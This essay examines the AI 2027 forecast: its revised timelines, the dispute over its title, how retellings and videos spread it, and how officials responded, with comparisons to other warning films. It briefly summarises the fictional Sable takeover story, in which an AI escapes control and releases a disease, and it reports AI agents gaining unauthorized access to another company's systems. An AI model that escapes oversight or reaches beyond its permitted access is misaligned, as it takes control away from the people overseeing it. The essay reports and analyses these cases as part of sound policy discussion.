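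Two changes of judgment account for much of the shift to earlier dates. Both forecasters decided that METR's time horizon was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder needs, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), so at four months per doubling this change alone makes his date about six months earlier.

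The November 2026 update was about a different and harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. An AI company would choose this AI alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and he expected it sooner than his colleagues did. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI down. They gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

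METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It had also guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times the historical rate. In *AI 2027*, AI doesn't reach that level until about five months later.

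This was another forecasting error, in the other direction. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an AI speedup that large by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. The authors couldn't settle on a cause. They then tried several simpler methods, most of which gave dates for the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

Readers still disagree about how much this vindicates the scenario. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had earlier written about titotal's critique, thought the new forecasts had moved in the right direction but slightly too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thought people should have changed their minds months before METR's report. He wasn't much interested in who had been wrong before. He advised having a plan that works whether or not superintelligence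 comes in 2027.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that the report is evidence only about the automation of AI research. Going from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts in every field might require data from those fields, which could be slow to collect. Someone who expected that bottleneck before November has no reason to stop expecting it now. The objection is a good one, and it applies to praise for *AI 2027* as well as to the new forecast. The automation of AI research, which the scenario depends on most, is ahead of the scenario's schedule, but that doesn't confirm the jump to superintelligence that follows.

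The earlier verdict now looks wrong, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Officials who stopped listening to forecasts of fast progress after November 2025 would have done so at a bad time.

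### The dispute over the title

When Scott Alexander introduced the scenario on Astral Codex Ten, he said it kept its year because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing the story "would be annoying".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and probably the best-known writer on the danger of AI, was harsher in an online discussion. He thought the title "AI 2027" presented the scenario as prophecy and gave up credibility in 2027 for short-term gains. He had kept quiet at launch because he didn't expect a complaint to make any difference. Kokotajlo answered that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice early in the project and would probably have picked another title if he had objected. Yudkowsky accepted that his silence might have been a mistake.

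The team had run a survey to choose the name, and Kokotajlo looked up his own answers. His first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", because he saw the project as the sequel to his 2021 essay about 2026. His second was "Crunchtime 2027" and his third "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Discussions with the others had convinced him that the title should be short and include the year. In hindsight, he thought only his third choice would have been better. Someone else pointed out that the survey had listed that title with a web address containing 2027.

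Other people in the discussion defended the title, for different reasons:

- One thought no alternative would have attracted as much attention, and that this was worth it as long as readers understood the dangers.
- Oliver Habryka, whose organization built the scenario's website, argued that people who believe AGI is that close should say so loudly, so that others can prepare and can correct them if it doesn't happen.
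- Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, thought the forecast was too aggressive but the title hardly mattered. If AI is clearly extraordinary by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the year against the authors. If it isn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have saved them.

In another discussion, a reader asked why the team hadn't chosen 2029 or 2030, between Kokotajlo's median and Lifland's. The reader argued that the public would find even 2030 absurdly soon, and that once 2027 passed, many people would conclude that these forecasters are always wrong. A co-author replied that the story was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, because giving one person the final say works better than writing by committee. The co-author had given some weight to warning people that events could happen very soon, but said that a catchy year wasn't an explicit consideration.

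Yudkowsky's charge seems unfair about the team's motives. They took the year from a forecast Kokotajlo had held since 2022, rather than picking the most alarming number. But they chose to put it in the title, and Yudkowsky was right that this would hurt them. Lifland told Filan that the name made people focus on the timeline more than the team had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the team's median. He still thinks many readers moved in the right direction by taking a fast timeline seriously.

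Barak considered only what people will think at the end of 2027, but the damage began two years earlier, when reporters treated the year in the title as the old forecast and compared it with the new one. A title without a year would have made that comparison harder to make, although the chapters would still have had dates.

### A film attacked over a present fact

Kathryn Bigelow's thriller *A House of Dynamite* (2025) also drew an official rebuttal, but over a number anyone could look up. In the film, someone launches a single nuclear missile at Chicago. The United States fires two interceptors, and both miss. The fictional defense secretary, told the odds, complains that $50 billion has bought a coin toss.

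The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the real interceptors, circulated an internal memo about the film on October 16, 2025. Bloomberg obtained the memo and reported on it in *Pentagon Frets Over ‘A House of Dynamite’ Doomsday Scenario* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). TheWrap's *Pentagon Insists ‘A House of Dynamite’ Nuclear Attack Is ‘Vastly Different’* quotes the agency's main claim, that its interceptors "have displayed a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade". The agency accepted that the film's interceptors miss for dramatic effect.

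Senator Edward Markey (2025) sided with the film in a public letter to the real defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, on October 30. Markey cited a 55% figure that the Washington Post had taken from the American Physical Society, an association of physicists. He accused the department of misleading the public and asked for the full test record, the data behind the 100% figure, an account of how realistic the tests were, and the testing plans for the next five years.

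Both sides could defend their numbers, because they were counting different tests.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 50%, in the film | A rounded chance that an interceptor hits |
| 55%, in Markey's letter | Hits in 20 tests since 1999 |
| 100%, in the agency's memo | Tests of today's interceptors over more than a decade |

Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a longtime critic of the system, explained the difference in *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right* (2025) by noting that there had been only three tests in the last decade. The agency has a fair argument for preferring recent tests, since engineers may have fixed faults in the older interceptors. But three hits in three tests are weak evidence that the system is reliable. If the true chance of a hit were 50%, the agency would still get three in a row one time in eight (0.5³ = 12.5%).

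The 55% is also inexact. It represents 11 hits in 20 tests, so reclassifying one test changes it by five percentage points. Grego describes a 2006 test that the agency called a hit but the Pentagon's testing office scored as "no kill" because the interceptor struck only a glancing blow.

The film's coin-toss odds also apply to each interceptor, and the United States fires two. If each has a 50% chance of hitting and they fail independently, both miss one time in four. The real chance that both miss could be higher because two interceptors of the same design may share a fault. One of the film's interceptors fails because of a malfunction that, Grego notes, also caused three of the real test failures.

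Grego's main complaint is that neither side's number shows how well the system would work in a real attack. Every test has been simple, and so is the attack in the film, a single missile with no decoys. A capable enemy would probably send several warheads hidden among decoys. The system has never been tested against that, so the film may overstate its effectiveness.

Bigelow came out of the dispute well. She had kept her distance from the Pentagon but had former Pentagon staff on set as technical advisers, and the 50% figure they let through held up when challenged by the agency best placed to refute it. If the writers had made the figure up, the agency could easily have dismissed the film. The dispute also ended quickly because the tests had already happened, whereas Kokotajlo could only ask his critics to wait.

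Neither the agency nor Markey argued about whether someone will fire a missile at Chicago. The film gives no probability for that, so its makers could win the argument about interceptors without having to show that such an attack is likely.

### What research on false alarms suggests

Researchers have found mixed evidence on whether a failed warning makes the next one less credible, as people often assume. They have mostly studied weather warnings.

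In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. This is good evidence because it counts casualties rather than opinions, though places with many false alarms may differ in other ways.

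In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) found no such effect in surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but respondents thought the warnings were more accurate than that and had little idea of the false alarm rate in their own county. The actual rate there didn't predict whether they said they would take shelter. People may not do in a storm what they say they would in a survey, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other.

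Research on hurricane evacuations gives another reason to doubt that one failed prediction does much harm. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents who faced Hurricane Fran about two months after Hurricane Bertha had missed them. The earlier false alarm had little effect on whether they evacuated.

The most useful result for a forecaster comes from an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). People decided night after night whether to treat a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer. They followed the advice less when the computer gave many false alarms, but modestly reducing the number made little difference. Telling people the probability of freezing helped more, leading them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

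Stating a probability helps because readers then know how often to expect nothing to happen. If forecasters issue a warning whenever a disaster has a 20% chance, four out of five warnings will be followed by no disaster, even if every probability is right. Someone who saw the 20% has less reason to feel cheated. Krishnan might have been less angry about a scenario with Kokotajlo's chance of AGI by the end of 2027 printed under the title.

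This research applies less directly to predictions of catastrophe than to tornado warnings. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse Now?*, collected 79 predictions of a climate-related apocalypse and found that the dates of 48 had already passed. They worried that failed predictions undermine trust in climate science, but they didn't measure trust.

Applying this to officials takes some guesswork. A resident of Alabama hears many tornado warnings and loses an hour in the basement if one is false. An official may act on a warning about AGI once in a career, in public, and then have to explain it to colleagues who thought the idea was ridiculous. One failed date could therefore reduce a ministry's trust in such warnings more than one false tornado warning reduces a resident's, but nobody seems to have tested this.

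### Leaving out the date

Yudkowsky followed his own advice about titles in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Nate Soares. The book includes a story, set in no specified year, about an AI called Sable, built by an invented company named Galvanic. Sable escapes the company's control, gathers money and human helpers, and releases a disease that makes people depend on Sable for treatments. Humanity eventually dies out.

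Yudkowsky and Soares offer the Sable story as an illustration and expect its details to be wrong, so newspapers can't report that they have postponed it. They argue that the ending is much easier to predict than the path, just as someone playing a top chess program can be sure of losing without predicting the moves.

The drawback is that Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is very hard to test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint about the book's whole case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, so they have a commercial interest in rejecting that case, but their objection has force. A year without disaster is no evidence against the Sable scenario, because Yudkowsky and Soares can always answer that nobody has built a powerful enough AI yet. *AI 2027* at least makes predictions that readers can check along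 the way.

An official also loses the information needed to schedule anything. Training inspectors might take three years and negotiating a treaty ten, so a government that doesn't know whether it has three years or thirty can't tell which to start first.

When a book gives no date, readers can still infer one from its author's other statements. Yudkowsky has a public bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI will end the world before 2030. In the discussion about the *AI 2027* title, one participant argued that the bet and Yudkowsky's posts amounted to a forecast of around 2028 to 2030, and that people should judge him by it.

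### Recommending a future

After the trouble over 2027, the same team tried writing a scenario that wasn't mainly a forecast. In *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They also make AI research public so each can check what the other is doing.

The AI Futures Project recommends that governments adopt its plan and predicts only what would happen afterward, so if no deal comes in 2029, that won't be a failed forecast. The group doesn't expect its audience to take the advice. "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good," Kokotajlo said in Axios' *First look*.

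The predictions in *AI 2040* depend on governments adopting its plan. This protects the authors from most headlines about missed dates, but it also takes away their best way of earning trust. People listened to Kokotajlo in 2025 partly because much of his 2021 essay had come true. If governments ignore the plan, as he half expects, *AI 2040* can't add to that record because nobody will find out whether its predictions were any good.

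A recommendation also invites the objection that its authors have assumed the hard part. In the first comment under the AI Futures Project's launch post, a reader pointed out that political leaders would have to accept the AI safety community's view of the problem by about 2028. The reader also asked why no government in the story takes over the AI companies, which would be popular and might be legal. These are political questions that benchmark data cannot answer.

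The plan's timetable could still be wrong. The deal in the story comes "only in the nick of time", about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. Four months after publication, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, a government that followed the story's calendar would start negotiating about two years after the most dangerous period had begun. The authors now want the companies to pause first and an international agreement to follow. Their policies may still make sense after the change, but an official who remembers only the number in the title will think there is plenty of time.

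### Publishing several futures

The Centre for Future Generations, a research organization in Brussels, avoided committing to one future by publishing its five scenarios together. One of them will probably look roughly right however AI develops over the next few years, so a reporter can't say that the set has failed.

A set of scenarios that covers both fast growth and stagnation will include the right answer whether or not the group that wrote it understands AI, so its success doesn't show good judgment. The set also doesn't help an official decide how much money and staff to put into preparing for each scenario unless it indicates which are more likely.

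The planners could fix this by attaching probabilities, but that would leave them open to failure again. The Brier score is a standard way to grade such forecasts. A grader takes the difference between each scenario's stated probability and its result (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), squares each difference and adds up the squares. A lower score is better. The table compares a group that gives each of five mutually exclusive scenarios 20% with a group that gives 60% to its favorite and 10% to each of the others.

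| Forecast | Brier score if the favorite happens | Brier score if another scenario happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for each scenario | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 60% for one, 10% for the rest | 0.20 | 1.20 |

The cautious group scores 0.80 whatever happens. The group that favors one scenario can score much better or much worse, so its score is some evidence of how well it understands AI, especially after several rounds. Because real scenarios often overlap, the planners would first have to define them so that exactly one can come true. They would also have to set a grading date, which brings back some of the risk that a set of scenarios was supposed to avoid.

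## How many people each form reaches

A group that publishes five scenarios with probabilities writes for a small audience. *AI 2027* reached a much larger one by telling a single story. Kokotajlo and colleagues counted almost a million visitors to the website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 people watched the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interview two of the writers. A popular film reaches far more people. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, on November 20, 1983.

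### Visitors, views and tickets

In an appeal for donations, the AI Futures Project (2025) also said that *AI 2027* had had about a million unique visitors. That doesn't show how many people finished the story, since a visitor may leave after ten seconds. Someone who opens the site on a phone and then on a laptop will also usually be counted twice.

Many more people came across the scenario through a video. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, retold *AI 2027* on YouTube and expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. The video had 8.9 million views by December 2025, and 80,000 Hours later reported more than 10 million. By December, people had spent about 1.4 million hours watching it. The website's million visitors would have had to stay an average of 84 minutes each to match that. Few websites keep visitors that long, so people probably spent more time on the video than on the scenario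 itself.

Hollywood films have even larger audiences. *A House of Dynamite*, the film that annoyed the Missile Defense Agency, had 22.1 million views in its first three days on Netflix. *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023), which is about a rogue AI, took about $571 million at cinemas worldwide. If the average ticket cost $8 to $10, that is 57 to 71 million tickets. The novel *Ghost Fleet* doesn't seem to have a public sales figure.

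| Work | What the count measures | Count | Approximate hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* website | Unique visitors | 1 million | Unknown |
| *AI 2027* video | YouTube views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 1.4 million |
| *The Day After* | Estimated viewers of one broadcast | 80 to 100 million | 160 to 200 million |
| *A House of Dynamite* | Netflix views in three days | 22.1 million | 41 million |
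| *Dead Reckoning* | Tickets, estimated from revenue | 57 to 71 million | 155 to 195 million |

The hours for *The Day After* and *Dead Reckoning* assume that everyone watched to the end. That is more realistic for *Dead Reckoning*, whose cinema audiences had paid and would have had to walk out, than for *The Day After*, which people watched on television at home.

Views, tickets and sales measure different things. The average YouTube view of the *AI 2027* video lasted about nine and a half minutes, less than a third of the video's length. Netflix calculates views by dividing the total hours watched by the running time, so two people who each stop halfway count as one view. Someone who buys a novel may never open it, or may pass it around an office, as the head of the Navy did with *Ghost Fleet*. Novels also take longer to finish. If *Ghost Fleet* takes ten hours to read, 140,000 people who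 finished it would have spent as much time on it as all the viewers of the *AI 2027* video combined spent watching.

An hour spent on one form can have more effect than an hour spent on another. 80,000 Hours guesses that an hour spent watching its videos is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. Viewers are less likely to be the people it wants to recruit, and they may be watching with only half their attention. But most of them would never have found the website.

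Who watches matters even more to someone trying to influence a government. One attempt to rank AI safety videos gives an average viewer a weight of 1 and suggests a weight of perhaps a billion if the only viewer is the American president. By that measure, Joe Biden's viewing of *Dead Reckoning* would count for more than all the film's ticket buyers together. The billion is invented, but a president's weight must be very large, because a president can sign executive orders, which almost no other viewer can do.

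The AI Futures Project also runs tabletop exercises, which reach far fewer people than YouTube. In each one, 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing roles such as the president, China or the head of an AI company. The group had run about 35 by 2025, for a total of 280 to 490 places and at most about 2,000 hours of participation, roughly a seven-hundredth of the time people spent on the video. It planned several sessions for senior officials in Washington. If even 20 of the players wrote AI policy, the exercises could easily have affected policy more than a million views did.

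### What an hour of attention costs

The *AI 2027* video cost about $160,000, including staff time, or $0.11 per hour watched. A separate estimate, based on a lower value for staff time, was $126,000, which would be $0.09 per hour.

The video got about 545 minutes of viewing per dollar, which is very cheap, and its viewers had chosen to watch. By comparison, a 30-second advertisement during the 2025 Super Bowl cost about $8 million and reached about 120 million Americans, or 7.5 minutes per dollar.

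The low cost was partly luck, though. 80,000 Hours' next video, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", had a slightly larger budget and got 2.7 million views at $0.39 per hour watched. Together, the two videos cost about $0.18 per hour. That figure or a higher one is a better estimate for a third video, since both did far better than their makers expected and other groups rarely report their failures publicly.

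*The Day After* cost $7 million, or around $22 million in 2025 dollars. Spread over 200 million hours of viewing, this also comes to about $0.11 an hour. But the television network ABC paid for it, not the campaigners who hoped to benefit. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of the film's reception, quotes an activist who was delighted that "ABC is doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue".

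ABC lost money on the film, at least on the night. According to Overpeck, the network eventually sold all 25 advertising spots, each for less than the $135,000 it had first asked. It therefore earned at most about $3.4 million from them, less than half of what the film cost. Studios can earn much more when the danger mostly serves to set up a chase, as in *Dead Reckoning*, whose audience paid to see a film about a rogue AI. An advocate who persuades a studio to make the film may therefore spend nothing, but the studio will decide what stays in.

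### What a retelling leaves out

ABC's wish for a large audience changed *The Day After*. Brandon Stoddard, the executive who had the idea, first imagined a four-hour miniseries, but the network cut it to about two hours to save money. The filmmakers turned down the Pentagon's help because it wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war. They also removed a reference to American Pershing missiles in Western Europe that supporters of nuclear deterrence thought inflammatory. Overpeck argues that leaving out current politics made commercial sense for a network worried about losing advertisers. Viewers saw vividly what nuclear war would do to a Kansas town but learned very little about what might cause one. That omission was serious for policymakers, but perhaps not for the film's main point, which was that people wouldn't survive by digging a hole and covering it with a door, as a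 Defense Department official had suggested they could.

With *AI 2027*, the omissions came later, when other people retold it. In 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, the organization promised that its video would include criticisms and counterarguments, and recommended reading the original as well. One critic thought the video still lacked three important caveats:

- The forecast depends heavily on the authors' own intuitions.
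- The way they built their model largely determined its dates, whatever the data showed.
- It relies on METR's time horizons, which have problems of their own.

The first two complaints are fair, and AI 2027 conceded part of both after titotal's critique. The third is slightly overstated, since Lifland put more weight on the benchmarks-and-gaps method.

The critic also thought the video implied that most experts agreed with the scenario, even though 76% of respondents to a 2025 survey of AI researchers thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to lead to AGI. Experts have since proved too pessimistic about AI progress, so the survey is now a poor argument against the forecast, but the video should still have told viewers in 2025 that most of the field disagreed.

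Some of this loss is due to the medium. A video has no footnotes, so any caveat takes time away from the story. The average viewing of this one lasted under ten minutes, so many people would have missed anything the presenter said near the end.

Other people then repeat the retelling. In China, several articles and videos about *AI 2027* described it as 76 pages long, when it has 71. The mistake is trivial, but it suggests their creators copied from one another instead of opening the report. A misunderstanding about what the year in the title means could spread the same way.

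80,000 Hours later made a video of the Sable story from Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The producers say they adapted the fictional scenario and brought the audience "into that world", but they don't list what they changed. They interviewed Soares for five hours and used only part of it. Viewers' comments give some idea of what went missing. One viewer didn't understand how Sable stopped its competitors, why its virus stopped at 10%, or what it was trying to achieve when it killed everyone. Another thought the video was still too technical for a general audience. Explaining Sable's strategy properly would have helped the first viewer, but it would also have made the video longer and more technical.

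Cutting details did less harm to the Sable story than to *AI 2027*. The book's story has no dates, so its video had no forecast to misrepresent. *AI 2027*'s forecast owed much of its credibility with analysts to ranges, assumptions and dissenting estimates that a 40-minute film will mostly leave out.

Turning a dated scenario into a film brings it to millions of people, but most of them will see the most dramatic version of the forecast and few of the reasons to doubt it. The general audience doesn't seem to mind, since 97% of those who rated the *AI 2027* video liked it. But when the forecast year passes, or when an adviser who has seen only the video describes the scenario to a minister, people will blame the scenario's writers for a certainty they never expressed.

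The producers could avoid much of this by having the presenter give Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, which takes ten seconds. The presenter should do this in the first few minutes, while most of the audience is still watching. Mentioning the uncertainty probably wouldn't have ruined the video, since its producers credit its success to the story, the cinematic look and a strong opening, none of which requires certainty about the year. For the Sable video, they interviewed people who disagreed about the book and explained their own doubts.

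### Whether an audience becomes pressure

Reaching the public influences policy only if viewers change their minds or start caring more, enough of them do something officials notice, and the officials respond in the way the filmmakers wanted. *The Day After* is the best case for testing whether this happens, because it had a huge audience and researchers were ready to study it.

Some people think *The Day After* influenced government policy, including David Craig, a television producer and professor who wrote *Apocalypse Television: How "The Day After" Helped End the Cold War*. In GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023), Craig argues that a fictional film could reach more people than news programs about the arms race did. The ratings support his claim about reach. About 46% of American households with a television watched the film, as did 62% of those with a set on at the time.

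The evidence on opinion is much less favorable. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) found that *The Day After* neither changed people's views of nuclear arms nor set off a new campaign against them. The study used random telephone surveys taken before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast, along with messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counseling services and antinuclear groups. The only surprise was that the film helped President Reagan, although many of its supporters had hoped it would discredit his policies.

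One reason may be that there were few people left to persuade. As many as eight in ten Americans already supported a freeze on nuclear weapons in 1982, although about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honor one. Hundreds of thousands of people had marched in New York that June, 17 months before the film. Campaigners held viewing parties, and members of Physicians for Social Responsibility appeared on more than 150 television programs. But the movement already existed, and a vigil in Lawrence on the night of the broadcast drew a little over 500 people.

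Polls about policy can miss other effects. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, interviewed households two weeks before the film and again afterward. Nuclear war was more on people's minds afterward, and they were more likely to say they would do something to prevent it, especially if they had watched. They also felt less able to make a difference and thought survival less likely and less desirable. That combination is bad for a campaign because people who feel helpless may not follow through on their intentions.

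Many of these changes also appeared among people who hadn't seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity around it, which is plausible after weeks of magazine covers and debate. But that week the first Pershing missiles also arrived in West Germany, and the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva. Either event could have made people who hadn't seen the film worry about nuclear war.

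The evidence on other films is similarly mixed. *Amerika*, a 1987 ABC miniseries about life under Soviet occupation, frightened people on the other side of politics. According to EPPC (1987), a conservative research center, William Adams, one of Crossen's co-authors, found that 45% of respondents thought America spent too much on its military before the series, compared with 42% of viewers afterward. The State of SIE, a report on entertainment with a social purpose, cites a study by Anthony Leiserowitz which found that people who had seen *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film about sudden climate change, were more worried about global warming than people who hadn't. Some of them may have seen it because they were already worried, and even a strong effect on viewers changes national opinion very little if most of the country doesn't see the film.

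### What the White House did with the audience

Officials also influence how people interpret public reaction. Two days before ABC broadcast *The Day After*, Reagan wrote in his diary that the film was "anti-nuke" propaganda and that his administration would "take it over" as an argument for its existing policy. Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC straight after the film. He agreed that nuclear war was unacceptable and said this was why America kept a deterrent and wanted to reduce both sides' arsenals.

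The White House had also prepared for calls. The forms in the Reagan Library's *Telephone Call Tally Sheets (Comments)* (1983) begin with a script in which the operator thanks the caller, says that nothing matters more to the president than preventing nuclear war, and asks whether Reagan is "on the right track in trying to reduce the number of Nuclear Weapons". Someone horrified by the film who wanted a freeze could honestly have answered yes, and staff could have counted that as support. Although the form had a line for callers who opposed both nuclear war and the president, an adviser would have had trouble reading many of the calls as pressure to change course.

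Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David on October 10, almost six weeks before the public saw it, so it did not reach him through its audience. In *Diary Entry*, Reagan (1983) called it "very effective" and said it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that America had to have a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy. Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable effect on what he did. Reagan went ahead with the Pershing missiles and kept backing the missile shield plan he had announced in March.

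Reagan became more interested in talking to the Soviet Union around this time. In the same entry in which he planned to take over the film, he wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to tell them America had no such intention. He also described a "most sobering" briefing that day on the plan for nuclear war. The film may have helped prepare him for that briefing. The film's effect on him is very hard to separate from the briefing's, and neither effect depended on the 100 million people who watched the film on television two days later.

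### Evidence for AI

Whether reaching a mass audience about AI creates pressure on governments is mostly untested. 80,000 Hours says it doesn't have good data on who watches its videos or whether the videos change anyone's behavior, and its staff were unsure what to ask viewers to do. For the Sable video, they built a web page with next steps, which at least lets them count the people who take one.

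Kokotajlo and colleagues did not expect a great public outcry about AI. Soon after publication, they defended their prediction that in 2027 only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's poll, even with AI hackers in the news. In the same poll, 1% had recently named climate change. By this measure, an issue can worry many people without becoming a reason for how they vote.

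A warning can also get lawmakers' attention without a film. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, September 2026) reported that a researcher resigning from Anthropic had "jolted awake" some members of Congress by saying that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The senators' bill was already in the works, so the warning probably added urgency to it without putting it on the agenda. It is unclear whether members were reacting to the researcher or to voters who had heard the same thing.

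Researchers could test the public route by measuring whether the next big video prompts people to contact Congress. Congressional offices keep records of calls and letters from constituents. If a few offices shared weekly counts of messages about AI, researchers could compare the weeks before and after the video's release and ask callers what had prompted them. Crossen and colleagues did something similar in 1983. Such a study would cost far less than making another video.

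## What presidents and legislators did after reading or watching

Messages from voters influence a government slowly. A story can influence it without going through the public if someone in high office reads or watches it, and for a few stories we know something about what that person did next.

### Vance and the question of a pause

In a May 2025 interview, Vice President JD Vance told New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had "actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", though he hadn't listened to the episode. Vance didn't name the paper, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*. Douthat had recently interviewed Kokotajlo and introduced him as a researcher with a dramatic forecast about 2027.

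Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. If America paused, he said, China might carry on, "and then we find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.?"

Some critics of *AI 2027* think this answer shows that the scenario failed. They say most of the story is a thriller about an arms race, so a politician will finish it more afraid of China than of the AI. In their view, officials who think they have to choose between pausing and beating China will never pause.

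Defenders of *AI 2027* point out that American officials have treated new technologies as contests with China for more than a decade, so Vance didn't need the scenario to make him think about the race. They were surprised that a vice president would discuss a pause over the danger of losing control of AI and not immediately reject it.

The defenders are right that Vance started out dismissive of AI safety concerns. In February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, he told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. His later answer to Douthat, "I don't know," was softer. But Douthat was the one who brought up the pause, and few politicians would tell an interviewer that they planned to press on with an AI that was out of control.

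Vance also seems to have absorbed only part of the argument. In the scenario's slowdown ending, China doesn't pause, but America has so much more computing power that it can still stop for a few months. Kokotajlo and colleagues had therefore answered Vance's question in the paper he said he had read. He may have rejected their answer, forgotten it or not read that far. He also worried about an AI that serves China, but the Chinese AI in the scenario has its own goals and doesn't serve China.

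Vance disagreed outright with the scenario on jobs. He said that technology usually makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and gave the example of bank tellers, whose jobs survived the introduction of cash machines. He was more worried about what AI would do to people's relationships. He hoped the new pope would offer moral leadership on AI, because he didn't think the American government was equipped to.

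In the interview, Vance said on the record that he had read *AI 2027*, which is unusually good proof that it got his attention. The interview is weak evidence that the text changed his beliefs, and neither it nor his later remarks show any effect on the policy agenda or a decision. In Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), he is uneasy about people treating AI as a person, which is closer to what he told Douthat about relationships than to anything in *AI 2027*. Axios also notes that his tone differs from that of his administration, which has promoted deregulation and data centers.

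### Forecasters and members of Congress

Krishnan's anger over the scenario's date suggests that Vance isn't the only official to have reacted to it. Ivanka Trump, who was well connected but held no office, recommended Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* online in September 2024.

Officials who repeat a scenario's ideas without naming it may have got them elsewhere. Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would start a national AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and compared it to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to reach AGI. The commissioners may have read the essay, but people had been comparing AI with the bomb for years, so the resemblance alone can't show where the commissioners got the idea.

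Kokotajlo testified in person on September 30, 2026, before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. The hearing came after OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access in July to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to testify.

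*Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) contains Kokotajlo's five-minute opening talk. He gave a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028, the only date he offered, and added that it could happen "any year now". He introduced himself by saying that his job at OpenAI had included forecasting, but didn't mention *AI 2027*. He did refer to the film *Jurassic Park*. METR had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI, with six days on the premises. Kokotajlo compared this to being invited to Jurassic Park to investigate a worker's death and forbidden to ask about the other dinosaurs that had escaped.

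He recommended much more transparency from AI companies and a shift of computing power away from automating AI research. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for research and development, and that cutting that share to, for example, 10% would slow the race considerably.

Hawley instead used the hearing to promote a forthcoming bill that would make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He argued that anyone who breaks something should pay for it. A liability law might make companies more careful, but it wouldn't require them to follow either of Kokotajlo's recommendations.

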